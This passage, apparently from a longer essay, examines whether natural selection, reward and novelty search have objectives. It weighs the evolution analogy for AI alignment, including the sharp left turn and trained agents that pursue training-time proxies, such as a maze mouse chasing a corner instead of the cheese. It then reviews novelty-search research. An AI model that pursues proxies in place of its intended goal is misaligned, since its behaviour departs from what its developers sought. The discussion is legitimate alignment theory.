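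This is a good objection to the phrase "chosen at random". A biologist who knows that the city is covered in soot and birds hunt by sight can predict which colour will spread, but someone who knows only that selection picks traits at random can't. It is less clear that the objection gives natural selection a target. Light moths also survive and reproduce better in the breeder's shed, so "selection favours whatever survives and reproduces" is true in both cases, and the breeder's preference is the difference between them. The objection shows that survival and reproduction are the best general description of what favoured traits have in common. To turn that description into a target, we would still have to choose a measure of fitness, and the right measure varies with the ecology.

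Another commenter argued that the two descriptions are closer than they look. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection switches from favouring long fur to favouring short fur, but it has favoured "long fur if it is cold, short fur if it is warm" the whole time, and some animals do grow their coats by such a rule. Extending the rule to every possible circumstance would produce an enormous strategy equivalent to inclusive fitness. Real animals don't have this strategy because unused abilities decay and because brains that could work out the best response to everything require a lot of resources. On this account, selection could not have selected for fitness instead of particular traits, because selecting for fitness consists of selecting for particular traits.

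### The Go player

Sotala's critic also compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. Early in training, a tactic might work well against weak opponents, so training reinforces it. Once the opponents learn to defend against it, training stops reinforcing it. Nobody concludes from this that AlphaGo's training has no objective.

Sotala replied that AlphaGo is still rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a version of AlphaGo that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, then for winning again. The commenter answered that winning positions look very different against different opponents, just as surviving and reproducing look different among different dangers. Sotala thought that the winning positions don't differ much, since AlphaGo holds more territory in all of them. The commenter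 had already suggested that, similarly, surviving and reproducing always looks like having a lot of children.

The commenter has the stronger argument about the bacteria. Making a toxin helps a cell leave descendants, so it corresponds to a tactic in Go, not to winning. The toxin can go from helpful to harmful, or back, just as an opening in Go can. But Sotala is right that the two cases differ in another way. The rules of Go determined who wins before anyone trained a program to play it. No equivalent rule determines whether a slow type with more lifetime offspring has beaten a fast type with a higher growth rate. That depends on how crowding acts, which the organisms may change.

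Sotala also argues that AlphaGo's rewards consistently push it towards winning, whereas humans have a range of motives that help reproduction more or less directly, from wanting children to wanting to make great art. The commenter doubted that AlphaGo has an abstract drive to win, and guessed that it has separate drives for different situations on the board. Sotala accepted this but expected training to have shaped all of them in the same direction. If the commenter's guess is right, even a constant objective can produce a collection of proxies.

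### Whether reward is a target either

If fitness is only a measure of the strength of selection, the same may be true of reward in machine learning. One of the post's supporters drew this conclusion, citing a standard learning algorithm called REINFORCE. After an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, the algorithm changes the agent's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where α is the learning rate, G is the total reward that followed, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the same action more likely. The reward only determines how far the parameters move. The direction comes from what the agent actually did.

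The supporter's example is a simulated mouse that learned to reach cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the experimenters moved it, the mouse still went to the upper right. The mouse was doing exactly what training had reinforced, though someone who takes cheese to be the target of training would see a failure. The supporter thinks predictions about a trained system should start from the behaviour that training reinforced, and that comparing the system with a "true" outer objective only causes confusion.

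A sceptical commenter used the parallel against Sotala. If "fitness" is really just whatever traits are spreading at the moment, then a training objective is really just whatever parameter change reduces the loss on the current batch. It seems arbitrary to treat one as a real objective and the other as a fiction.

Natural selection and REINFORCE nevertheless differ in mechanism. In REINFORCE, a computer calculates the reward and uses it to change the agent. A biologist can estimate a moth's fitness in advance, but neither the birds nor any other part of natural selection uses that estimate. Fitness summarizes how well moths can be expected to survive and breed. The reward function is also written down separately from any agent, so an observer can ask what it would return in a maze that nobody has built yet. This is enough to preserve a target for the maze agent and the mouse, even if neither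 ever represents it. The case against fitness as a target therefore does not automatically carry over to AI training.

### Infanticide and family size

Sotala also disputes the argument from evolution's suggestion that humans did what selection favored until contraception let them have sex without having children. Sotala argues that desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a newborn dies within days unless somebody wants to look after it, and that people have always limited the size of their families.

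The evidence comes mostly from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which Sotala quotes at length. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, generally have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Sotala infers that evolution gave humans a way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works as it always has. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to forager attitudes, which would explain why families are shrinking.

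One commenter objected that the Ayoreo figure was probably an extreme case, and did not believe that ancient societies killed more than one child in three. The essayist Gwern pointed out that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the risks and physical strain of pregnancy. A third commenter thought Gwern had overstated the risk, and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. But even a mother who survives has used up food and time and delayed her later pregnancies.

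A more basic difficulty is that having fewer births can increase fitness. Suppose a forager can give birth every two years for 24 years, with each child having a 25% chance of growing up, or every four years, with a 60% chance. Short gaps give her 12 births and 3 grown children, while long gaps give her 6 births and 3.6 grown children. If anything like this was true of our ancestors, their restraint doesn't show that they valued other things above reproduction, because it might have been the best way to reproduce. Where nearly all children survive, the same restraint leaves parents with fewer grown children, because each birth they avoid means about one fewer adult.

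The figures for whole populations fit this interpretation. As one commenter noted, many rich societies now have fertility below replacement, meaning too few births to replace each generation, and foragers did not. So even if people weigh children against other things just as foragers did, the results have changed. Sotala agrees that birth rates are falling, but thinks it matters more that most individuals still want children, and notes that the fall is recent and may not continue. In a 2022 study, 22% of the people polled neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78% had or wanted them, which is good evidence that the wish for children is widespread. It doesn't show that people want as many as possible, because the 78% includes anyone who wants two children and could support five.

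In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell again relies on the fact that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. Low birth rates would also take a long time to undo this advantage. If women had 1.4 children each and replacement required 2.1, each generation would be two thirds the size of the one before, and the advantage would take about 23 generations to disappear. Cannell grants that history could have gone otherwise, and that we would not be here to observe it if it had gone badly enough, which makes our survival weaker evidence than it seems.

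### Offers that a fitness maximiser would accept

Gwern's stronger argument is about sperm banks. A few donors have had hundreds of children, and only their wish for many offspring sets them apart. An ordinary man could raise his fitness by more than 10,000% by donating, at almost no cost. Another commenter estimated that sending sperm by post costs about $125 and has roughly a 10% chance of pregnancy per cycle, or about $1,250 per pregnancy. Readers of Gwern's comment know about this opportunity but, as Gwern points out, keep reading instead of pursuing it, so ignorance does not explain why so few men donate.

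Sotala answered that sperm banks did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so selection did not favour that kind of behaviour, and no further explanation is needed. That seems correct, but the argument from evolution also says that men have motives that led to children in the past, and that they follow those motives even when a much better way to have children becomes available. Cannell replied in the same discussion that evolution works by running many experiments, most of which fail, so we should judge it by its most successful individuals, such as Genghis Khan and the most prolific sperm donors. This defends evolution's record by judging it on a tiny minority of people instead of people in general.

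Soares makes a similar point about motives with two imaginary offers. The first is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical faculty that does the same job for your fitness, but better, and to compensate exactly for any loss of attractiveness to partners. The second is that you die now and something then uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. A fitness maximiser would consider the second offer one of the best imaginable, but almost everybody would find it abhorrent.

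Soares considers the reply that no small change to human psychology would raise a person's fitness by much, because selection would probably have made it already. The reply may be right about how well human motives served fitness, but the offers concern what those motives are. Many evolutionary psychologists would agree with Soares. Since the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others have described animals as carrying out particular adaptations that tracked food, mates and kin, and have rejected the idea that brains represent fitness as something to maximise.

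Soares also concedes the main point of the objection about goals, that natural selection was not trying to make humans optimise any one thing. He agrees that it is nonsense to ask whether it "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genes. He denies that this is reassuring, because an AI system might find human wishes equally incoherent and carry on regardless. So the offers establish that people don't pursue fitness, but they can't establish that people have departed from natural selection's goal, and Soares does not need them to.

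### Weak and strong versions

In the discussion under the post, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution and agreed with the weak one. In that version, people still act on motives that once raised fitness, even though those motives often no longer do. Once a motive exists, it makes no difference what the process was selecting for. So if people train an AI system to pursue X in one setting, they have no particular reason to expect it to pursue X when the setting has changed enough.

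The strong version of the evolution analogy holds that evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness and that they now do things completely divorced from it, so there is strong reason to expect a trained system's behaviour to depart from its goal until it is practically unrecognisable. Sotala rejects this version, which requires evolution to have consistently optimised for one coherent thing. If it never did, "evolution had no single objective" explains modern behaviour just as well as "humans departed from evolution's objective".

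Sotala's critic replied that the weak version was the whole argument, and was enough to support a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the point at which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. Some human drives, such as the one that makes us breathe, more or less specify the behaviour. With others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, people have to work out what to do, so these drives can lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people learned to make vaccines on a large scale, set up international health bodies and eradicated smallpox without acquiring any new drives.

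Sotala found this example encouraging. People in the distant past would not have understood the technology, but they hated disease and would have cheered for anyone who ended it. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office work, yet we can still read Homer and understand what moves the characters. Sotala thinks we would generally be happy with an AI system that extended its values to new situations in that way.

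Sotala compares the motives of modern people with those of their ancestors and finds them much alike, while the critic compares the effects those motives once had with their effects now and finds a large change. Both can be right, and neither comparison requires evolution to have a goal. The weak version requires only that a motive once spread because of some effect and now persists without it. This is a claim about selected effects, like those biologists make about hearts and kidneys.

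Sotala's post is harder to defend when it suggests, more optimistically, that an AI system might keep its goals more reliably than humans did because its trainers can hold the criterion constant and aim at one thing from the beginning. A constant criterion still rewards the pursuit of anything that coincides with it in training. In the maze with red doors, for example, the reward never changed, but an agent that sought doors and one that sought red things would have scored equally well in training.

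### The 2025 book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the argument from evolution in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares and Yudkowsky describe selection's role in different ways. In an online comment about the example of ice cream, Yudkowsky wrote of "training humans exclusively on inclusive genetic fitness". *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book, describes natural selection and gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks) as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce "a required outward behavior". Somebody has set that requirement in gradient descent, but nobody set one for natural selection. Humans were trained "exclusively" on fitness only if fitness means whatever makes a gene variant spread, and in that case they were trained on a different thing in each environment.

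The supplement acknowledges that natural selection and gradient descent differ. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which could hold some 750 megabytes, and selection could add only a few bits of information to it per generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters after every batch of text. Soares and Yudkowsky infer that training is less likely than selection was to produce honesty or friendship, because genes had to use simple solutions, and being a real friend was a simple way of seeming like one, while a large network has room for many separate patterns of behaviour.

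Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same bottleneck. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection produces a genome, not an adult brain, and that no genome could guarantee that every adult it produced would want something as abstract as fitness. Selection's failure to produce such adults is therefore weak evidence about processes that shape a network directly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that a language model can already define inclusive fitness, whereas humans took thousands of years to develop the concept, though it accepts that understanding a goal doesn't guarantee adopting it. These criticisms would weaken the analogy even if evolution did have a target, because they concern how it would reach that target.

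*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects to the imaginary treatment that replaces a child's DNA. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, and selection acts on the unit of heredity. If selection favoured copies of the molecule as such, organisms would fill their cells with spare genomes, which would take very few resources. On this view, parents who want to pass on their traits already want what selection favoured, and their indifference to DNA is irrelevant. Whether that answers the thought experiment depends on whether treated children can pass on their parents' traits through the new machinery, which the thought experiment leaves open. If they can, heredity continues in another material, but if they can't, the parents have given up heredity as well as DNA.

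The book's example of sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, led to a similar dispute. Soares and Yudkowsky treat it as a case of people satisfying a taste without getting the nourishment that made the taste useful. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* replies that overeating is now a greater danger to health and fertility than hunger, so sucralose brings people closer to evolution's goals. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first concerns motives and the second concerns outcomes. People who use sucralose want sweetness, not calories, and using it may leave them with more surviving children. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objects to generalizing from a few odd human tastes to the claim that AI systems will end up with alien preferences however people train them, which it calls barely justified.

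*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes using dogs instead of humans in the analogy to AI training. Breeders chose dogs' living conditions and which dogs reproduced, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression. The essay includes the caveat that superintelligent dogs might still replace us with owners who loved them more.

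That last possibility is also the best reply to the analogy, since no breeder has tested what dogs would do with that much power. But the example avoids the objection about missing goals, because breeders had preferences about how dogs should behave. A sheepdog that kills sheep does not match those preferences, whatever biologists decide about fitness.

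## What novelty search optimises

Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search so that, unlike in dog breeding, nobody has to say what they want it to produce. It is easier to check whether novelty search really lacks an objective than whether natural selection does, because novelty search is a computer program whose selection rule anyone can read.

### The algorithm

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as neural networks that steer a robot. It scores them, lets the highest scorers reproduce with random changes, and repeats. The score usually measures progress towards what the programmer wants. In a maze, it might be how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. Lehman and Stanley keep the rest of the algorithm and replace this score with a measure of how unusual the robot's behaviour is:

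1. Run the robot and reduce what it did to a few numbers, called its behaviour descriptor. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Find the k nearest descriptors among those of the current population and those in the archive, which is a stored record of earlier behaviours.
3. Calculate the novelty score, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [sum of the distances from x to these k neighbours].
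4. If the score is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
5. Let the robots with the highest scores reproduce.

The program also checks whether each robot has reached the exit, but only to determine when to end the search. Reaching the exit helps a robot reproduce only if few robots have stopped there before.

### Scores on a ten-metre track

Suppose robots run along a track and the behaviour descriptor is the point where a robot stops, from 0 to 10 metres. Let k be 2, let the archive contain 1, 2 and 9, and leave the current population out of the calculation. A robot that stops at 5 is 3 metres from 2 and 4 metres from 9, so it scores 3.5. A robot that stops at 1.5 is half a metre from both 1 and 2, so it scores 0.5. The first robot reproduces and the program adds 5 to the archive, which changes some of the scores:

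| | Archive {1, 2, 9} | Archive {1, 2, 5, 9} |
|---|---|---|
| Score for stopping at 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for stopping at 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Score for stopping at 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Score for stopping at 10 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Largest distance from any point on the track to the archive | 3.5 | 2 |

A robot that stops at 5.2 now gets half its earlier score for the same behaviour. Meanwhile, the archive has improved by a fixed measure, which is how closely it covers the track. The point at 5.5 used to be 3.5 metres from the nearest archived behaviour, and now no point on the track is more than 2 metres from one.

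The novelty score and this measure of the archive don't always agree. With the original archive, stopping at 10 scored higher than stopping at 5, because the second-nearest neighbour of 10 was 8 metres away. But archiving 10 would have left the large gap between 2 and 9 unchanged. If k were 1, the highest-scoring point would have been 5.5, the middle of that gap. Lehman and Stanley use squared distances, which give distant neighbours more weight.

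### Experiments with mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an otherwise identical algorithm that selected for the objective, which in the mazes was to finish near the exit. They also tried selecting robots at random. All three methods used NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

| Task | Runs per method | Novelty search | Selection for the objective | Random selection |
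|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 solved | 40 solved | 21 solved |
| Hard maze | 40 | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 100 | 5 solved | 2 solved | not tested |
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit. When the robots that finished closest to the exit reproduced, the population got stuck in these dead ends, because every way out first led further from the exit. Under novelty search, robots that finished in a dead end no longer scored highly once many others had finished there. Robots that finished elsewhere then reproduced, and eventually one of their descendants reached the exit.

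In the walking task, a simulated robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could. Its behaviour descriptor was its position at each second, so under novelty search, falling over in a new way could score as well as walking. The best robot from novelty search went 13.7 metres, and the best from selection for distance went 6.8 metres.

*Abandoning Objectives* tested two mazes. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* added 360 random ones and ran each method ten times on each. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than either of the other two methods. But its success rate also fell as the mazes became harder, and no method reliably solved more than a few mazes whose shortest route to the exit was over 80 steps.

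These results show that where a search ends up can be a poor guide to its goal. Novelty search wasn't trying to reach the exit of the hard maze, but it did so in 39 of 40 runs because the walls limited the places where a robot could stop, and the exit was one of them. With two outer walls removed, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where there was always somewhere new to stop, and only 5 of 100 runs reached the exit.

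### What Lehman and Stanley mean by "no objective"

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that novelty is not an objective in the sense used in evolutionary computation, where an objective describes the part of the search space that researchers want the search to reach. Novelty favours no part of the space. It depends on what the search has already found, changes constantly, and has little to do with the task that the experimenter wants solved. Lehman and Stanley accept that people will go on arguing about the word "objective", but they think it should distinguish a fixed destination from novelty.

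This difference is real, but novelty search still has a selection rule. Lehman and Stanley insist that their algorithm is not a random walk, because it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and in describing the hard maze they call finding novel behaviour "the objective". The rule can also stay the same while the score it gives a behaviour changes. A newspaper editor who wants stories that nobody has printed yet applies the same rule every day, although a story that qualifies on Monday may have been printed elsewhere by Tuesday. In the terms Lehman later used with Ecoffet and Clune, novelty is the search's explicit incentive, but there is no state at which the search would be finished.

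Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that natural evolution has no final objective either. Its first reason is that evolution is not searching for any final organism. Its second is that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single-celled ones, so if reproduction were the objective, most of what we call evolutionary progress would be a move away from it.

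The argument about slow reproduction is weaker than the argument that evolution has no final organism. A slow breeder can outcompete a fast one if crowding reduces birth rates. An elephant's ancestors competed mostly with similar animals, so the fact that bacteria divide every few hours does not show that selection for reproduction was absent. The same chapter describes evolution as optimising reproduction while exploring many ways of life. Here too, the arguments support only the claim that evolution has no destination.

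### Wiegand's objective for the archive

Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that people think novelty search has no objective because they look at individual candidates. He thinks the search is really looking for a good archive, which should cover the space while staying efficiently packed. He defines these properties with a distance ε:

- An archive is an ε-cover if every point in the space is less than ε from some archived point.
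- It is an ε-packing if every two archived points are more than 2ε apart.
- It is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing. This means that no point in the space is as far as ε from the archive, but all the archived points are more than ε from one another.

On the track, {1, 2, 5, 9} is not a net for any ε. Covering the track requires an ε above 2, but packing requires an ε below 1 because the points at 1 and 2 are 1 metre apart. Without the point at 2, the archive is a net for an ε of 3, because every point on the track is still within 2 metres of a member and the closest members are 4 metres apart.

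A simple version of novelty search should build something close to a net. If it archives any behaviour that is more than ε from everything in the archive, archived behaviours will always be more than ε apart. If it also eventually finds every behaviour that qualifies, no point will be further than ε from the archive. This argument relies on using the distance to the single nearest neighbour. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, point out that averaging over several neighbours could violate the packing requirement. On the track with the original archive, a second robot that stopped at 9 would score 3.5, because its neighbours are 0 and 7 metres away, so the program might archive it even though it adds nothing.

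Wiegand tested his claim experimentally. In an earlier paper he had drawn parents directly from the archive, which most versions of novelty search don't do, so this time he added a separate population. He tried seven combinations of population sizes, from 2 parents with 8 offspring to 16 parents with 32, and ran each one 50 times for 500 generations. He counted a search as having converged when its cover had stopped improving and its measure of packing had overtaken its cover, which meant the search was adding points inside the region it had already explored. All seven combinations converged within 500 generations. The version without a separate population did not converge in that time, and extending its curves suggested that it would take longer than the others.

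These experiments greatly simplify novelty search. Each candidate was a list of five numbers, and Wiegand measured distances between those lists instead of between behaviours. He replies that this doesn't matter if the question is only whether an objective exists. That is reasonable, but the experiments still can't show how soon a search for robot behaviours would converge, since many different networks can make a robot stop in the same place. He also used only one value of k (3), one mutation size and one archive threshold, and, unlike NEAT's networks, his candidates could not grow more complex.

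Wiegand describes his estimate of packing as half the largest distance between two archived points, but by his definition packing depends on the smallest distance. The largest distance grows whenever the archive spreads out, even if some of its points are very close together. The five numbers also had no upper or lower limit, so no finite archive could cover the whole space. "Convergence" therefore means that the search stalled, and the archive need not have become a net for the whole space.

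Even so, Wiegand is right that the archive can have an objective while the individual scores keep changing. In a limited space, the archive also does well on the test of persistence and plasticity. In the track example, if someone deleted 5 from the archive, the score for stopping at 5.2 would go back up to 3.5, and selection would favour robots that filled the gap.

Natural selection has nothing that corresponds to the archive. When the air cleared and light moths became common again, it made no difference that there had been light moths before. Novelty search with a permanent archive would have given them a low score because similar moths were already in the archive. Selection does sometimes favour rare types, for example when animals prefer unusual-looking mates, but those types are rare in the living population and may have been common a century ago. So even if Wiegand is right that novelty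 search has a target, his argument doesn't extend to evolution.

### Covering a space that somebody chose

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search among behaviours, so it may end up covering the behaviour space evenly. This would be useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. A programmer can easily generate a random network to control a robot, but can't tell in advance where the robot will stop. In a test reported in *BR-NS* (2021), archive-based novelty search fully covered a small, bounded space, and its archive approached a uniform sample.

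A uniform random sample is not the same as an ε-net, however. If ten robots stop at random points on the track, on average about 3.5 of its ten one-metre sections will be empty. An evenly spaced archive of ten points would leave none empty. Bowman and Grindrod think a search with a memory should do better than random sampling for this reason.

They also think that novelty search has two "meta-objectives": to reach far across the space and to avoid leaving large holes in it. These conflict. In one of their tests on an unlimited plane, taking parents only from the most recent additions to the archive made the archive grow faster but left gaps in the middle. They recommend different methods depending on whether reach or density matters more. Novelty search doesn't determine how to weigh the two, so the person running the search has to decide.

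The choice of behaviour space matters even more. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty must fit the task, and *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) says that designers need prior knowledge of the system and the task to construct the space. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a bad choice. If a maze robot's behaviour were described only by the direction it faced at the end, robots could fill the archive with every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

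Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors in the hard maze. Recording a robot's position 200 times per run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference to how quickly novelty search solved the maze. Dividing the maze into a grid and treating all stops within a square as the same behaviour also made little difference, unless the squares were very large. With only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long. But when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. If a dead end and a useful corridor are equally far from the exit, they count as the same behaviour under this descriptor, so the search can miss the corridor.

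Which behaviours novelty search favours also depends on how distance is measured. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied a space where all possible behaviours lay on a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. In tests without an archive, novelty search covered the whole spiral only when distances followed the curve and mutations were equally likely to move a candidate either way along it. Otherwise, it favoured the outer turns.

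A large enough archive corrected this bias. As the outer turns filled up, the scores there fell, and selection drove the population back towards the centre. Here the archive helped by sending the search back to old areas, and Salehi and colleagues use this result to correct the usual explanation that archives help by preventing such returns. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 behaviours were too small to send the search back, and consistent success on the spiral took more than 1,000. In the hard maze, however, all 40 runs reached the exit when Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 behaviours. A search can therefore solve the experimenter's problem with an archive that might be too small to cover the space.

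Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) object in *Agent Spaces* that novelty search is subjective, because the diversity it achieves depends on what the person who chose the descriptor believed about the task. This makes its success hard to separate from that person's skill. One alternative is to record what an agent does in the same list of situations for every task, but Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to choose and weight the situations.

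Despite this subjectivity, a particular run has a definite target. Once the designer has written the descriptor and the distance measure into the program, anyone can use them to calculate the same scores. The subjectivity does mean that "novelty search covers the space of behaviours" is incomplete until somebody specifies the space, much as "fitness" is incomplete without a measure and an ecology.

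### Robots whose offspring vary

Novelty search also favours evolvability, although it never measures it. Biologists and computer scientists call a type "evolvable" if its descendants can vary in useful ways. Doncieux and colleagues define evolvability as how much of the behaviour space an individual's mutated offspring reach and how evenly they are spread over it. To estimate it in their robot experiments, they generated 5,000 extra offspring from each individual and counted how many squares of a 50-by-50 grid these offspring reached. They then discarded the extra offspring, so the estimates had no effect on the search.

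They compared five algorithms:

- novelty search that archives the most novel offspring
- novelty search that archives random offspring
- a search that rewards distance from the area already explored
- random selection
- selection for a fixed goal

Each of the five searches ran for 1,000 generations in three environments: a simple mathematical function, the hard maze and a simulated robotic arm that pushed a ball. In both versions of novelty search, individuals became highly evolvable and stayed that way even after the population had reached every accessible part of the space. In the other three searches, an individual's offspring reached less of the space and were less evenly spread. For example, the search that rewarded distance from the explored area pushed its population to the edges of the space, then favoured individuals whose offspring stayed there.

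The track shows why this might happen. Suppose two robots both stop at 5. The first robot's offspring all stop within 20 centimetres of their parent, while the second robot's offspring stop anywhere. With 5 in the archive, the first robot's offspring can score at most 1.7. The second robot's offspring can score 2 by stopping at 7 or 3 by stopping at 10, so they are more likely to reproduce. If they inherit the tendency to have varied offspring, it will spread. The two parents had the same novelty score, and the difference appears only in the next generation.

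Doncieux and colleagues tested whether this depends on the changing standard of novelty. They ran novelty search for a while, then replaced the population with random individuals. In some runs they also froze the set of behaviours used to measure novelty. Evolvability fell sharply in all the runs after the replacement. It soon recovered where the comparison set kept changing, but stayed low where the set was frozen. With a frozen set, "be novel" becomes an ordinary fixed objective, because the same behaviours always score highest. This is good evidence for Lehman and Stanley's view that novelty really differs from an ordinary objective.

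The word "inevitable" in the title is still too strong. Doncieux and colleagues discuss earlier studies, of walking robots and of mazes with narrow corridors, in which novelty search produced less evolvable individuals than selection for the objective did. They suggest that few offspring in these tasks could get from one novel behaviour to another because most mutations caused a fall or a crash. They also point to the population of only 25 in one of the maze studies. Both explanations are plausible, but Doncieux and colleagues did not test them. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) cites other work, using a different definition of evolvability, which also found that evolvability depends heavily on the algorithm.

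Evolvability is therefore something like the colour of the balls in Sober's sieve. The program selects robots for where they stop, and robots with varied offspring become common because of where those offspring stop. An observer who saw only the final population might think the search had been designed to produce adaptable robots.

### What an individual robot inherits

The archive's objective can't be an individual robot's target. No single robot can stop within 2 metres of every point on the track. A robot can at most help the archive cover the track, and whether it helps depends on when it appears. The first robot to stop at 5 reduced the largest gap, but an identical robot one generation later would have left the gap unchanged. We could say a search had failed if its archive had large gaps, but it would be odd to blame any particular robot.

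The novelty score applies to individual robots, but only at a given generation. "Stop far from everything in the archive at generation 40" is a definite standard, and anyone with a record of the run can check whether a robot met it. A robot that reproduced because of its high score met it by definition. If the same robot scores low at generation 41, it does so because the archive has grown, so calling it misaligned then would not describe anything about the robot itself.

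The robots have no reason to pursue novelty, either. A maze robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit, but it has no access to the archive. The program compares it with other robots and never rewards it for doing something different from what it did last time. A robot that goes to the same corner on every run can reproduce as easily as any other if few robots have stopped there. If such a robot pursues anything, it is more likely to be the corner than novelty.

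This gives each robot the kind of standard that biologists apply to hearts. If several generations of a robot's ancestors reproduced because they stopped at 5, the robot has inherited a tendency to stop there. The tendency exists because it had that effect, even though nobody wanted robots to stop at 5. If these robots stop when they detect a wall, and an experimenter moves the wall so that they stop at 8, they no longer do what their ancestors were selected for. Yet with 1, 2, 5 and 9 in the archive, stopping at 8 scores 2, while stopping at 5 again would score only 1.5.

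## Open-ended systems whose criteria change as they run

Novelty search keeps one rule throughout, and only the scores change. Some other open-ended systems change their tasks, some rewrite their own code, and one from November 2026 evolves its reward functions. If any program lacks an objective, it should be one of these. For each, we can ask what the system scores at a single step, what stays fixed over the whole run, who fixed it, and what a single product must do to survive or reproduce.

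### Programs that copy themselves

Tierra, the digital world in which parasites evolved, scores its programs on almost nothing. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Thomas Ray describes processor time as this world's energy and memory as its raw material. Programs use processor time to copy themselves into free memory, random mutations produce variants, and the variants that copy themselves fastest become common. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he had defined little in advance except the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' universe, meaning the computer's architecture.

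Two of Ray's mechanisms still influence which programs survive. A "time slicer" gives every program the same amount of processor time, and a "reaper" deletes the oldest programs or those that have made the most errors. If copying an instruction always takes the same time, a program with 40 instructions can make two copies of itself while the original 80-instruction program makes one. If Ray had allocated time in proportion to length, both would have copied themselves at the same rate. So the rule for allocating processor time helps determine whether selection favours short programs, although nobody wrote that preference into the code.

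Tierra's parasites were short because they lacked copying instructions and used those of longer host programs, so their success depended on the number of hosts, much as a tree's fitness depended on the number of other trees. The reaper's error count is a score, but nothing in Tierra calculates how well a program reproduces.

Researchers in artificial life call this intrinsic evolution because variation and selection arise from the system's own dynamics, whereas in extrinsic evolution somebody imposes them from outside. The difference can be a matter of degree. Avida, a later system, added computational rewards for programs that carried out logic tasks (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*), which brought back a criterion its designers had chosen.

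*TerraLingua* is a recent attempt at intrinsic evolution with language models. Its agents move around a grid, gather energy, reproduce, die, and leave behind texts that later agents can read and change. Nobody gives them a task, but they run on language models that were already trained on an objective. Selection for gathering energy and reproducing therefore acts on agents whose habits come largely from that training.

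### Passing a threshold

Lehman and Stanley think a fitness function is a poor model of nature. A search that uses one ranks candidates and discards most of the low-ranked ones. But oaks, mushrooms and bacteria all still exist, because each survives long enough to reproduce. On this view, evolution keeps finding new ways to meet this same requirement. In the simplest search of this kind, everything that meets a "minimal criterion" may reproduce, and exceeding it brings no advantage.

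This is a good model of why such different organisms coexist, but it leaves out competition between similar ones. Sotala's dark moths, with a fitness of 4, took over from light moths with a fitness of 3, even though both would pass the test "leave at least one surviving offspring" and a pure threshold would favour neither.

Even a pure threshold favours robots whose offspring are likely to pass, although the program never measures that likelihood. Suppose 90% of one robot's offspring pass and 60% of another's do, and their descendants inherit these rates. If all robots that pass have equally many offspring, the first family's size relative to the second grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, or about 7.6 over five generations.

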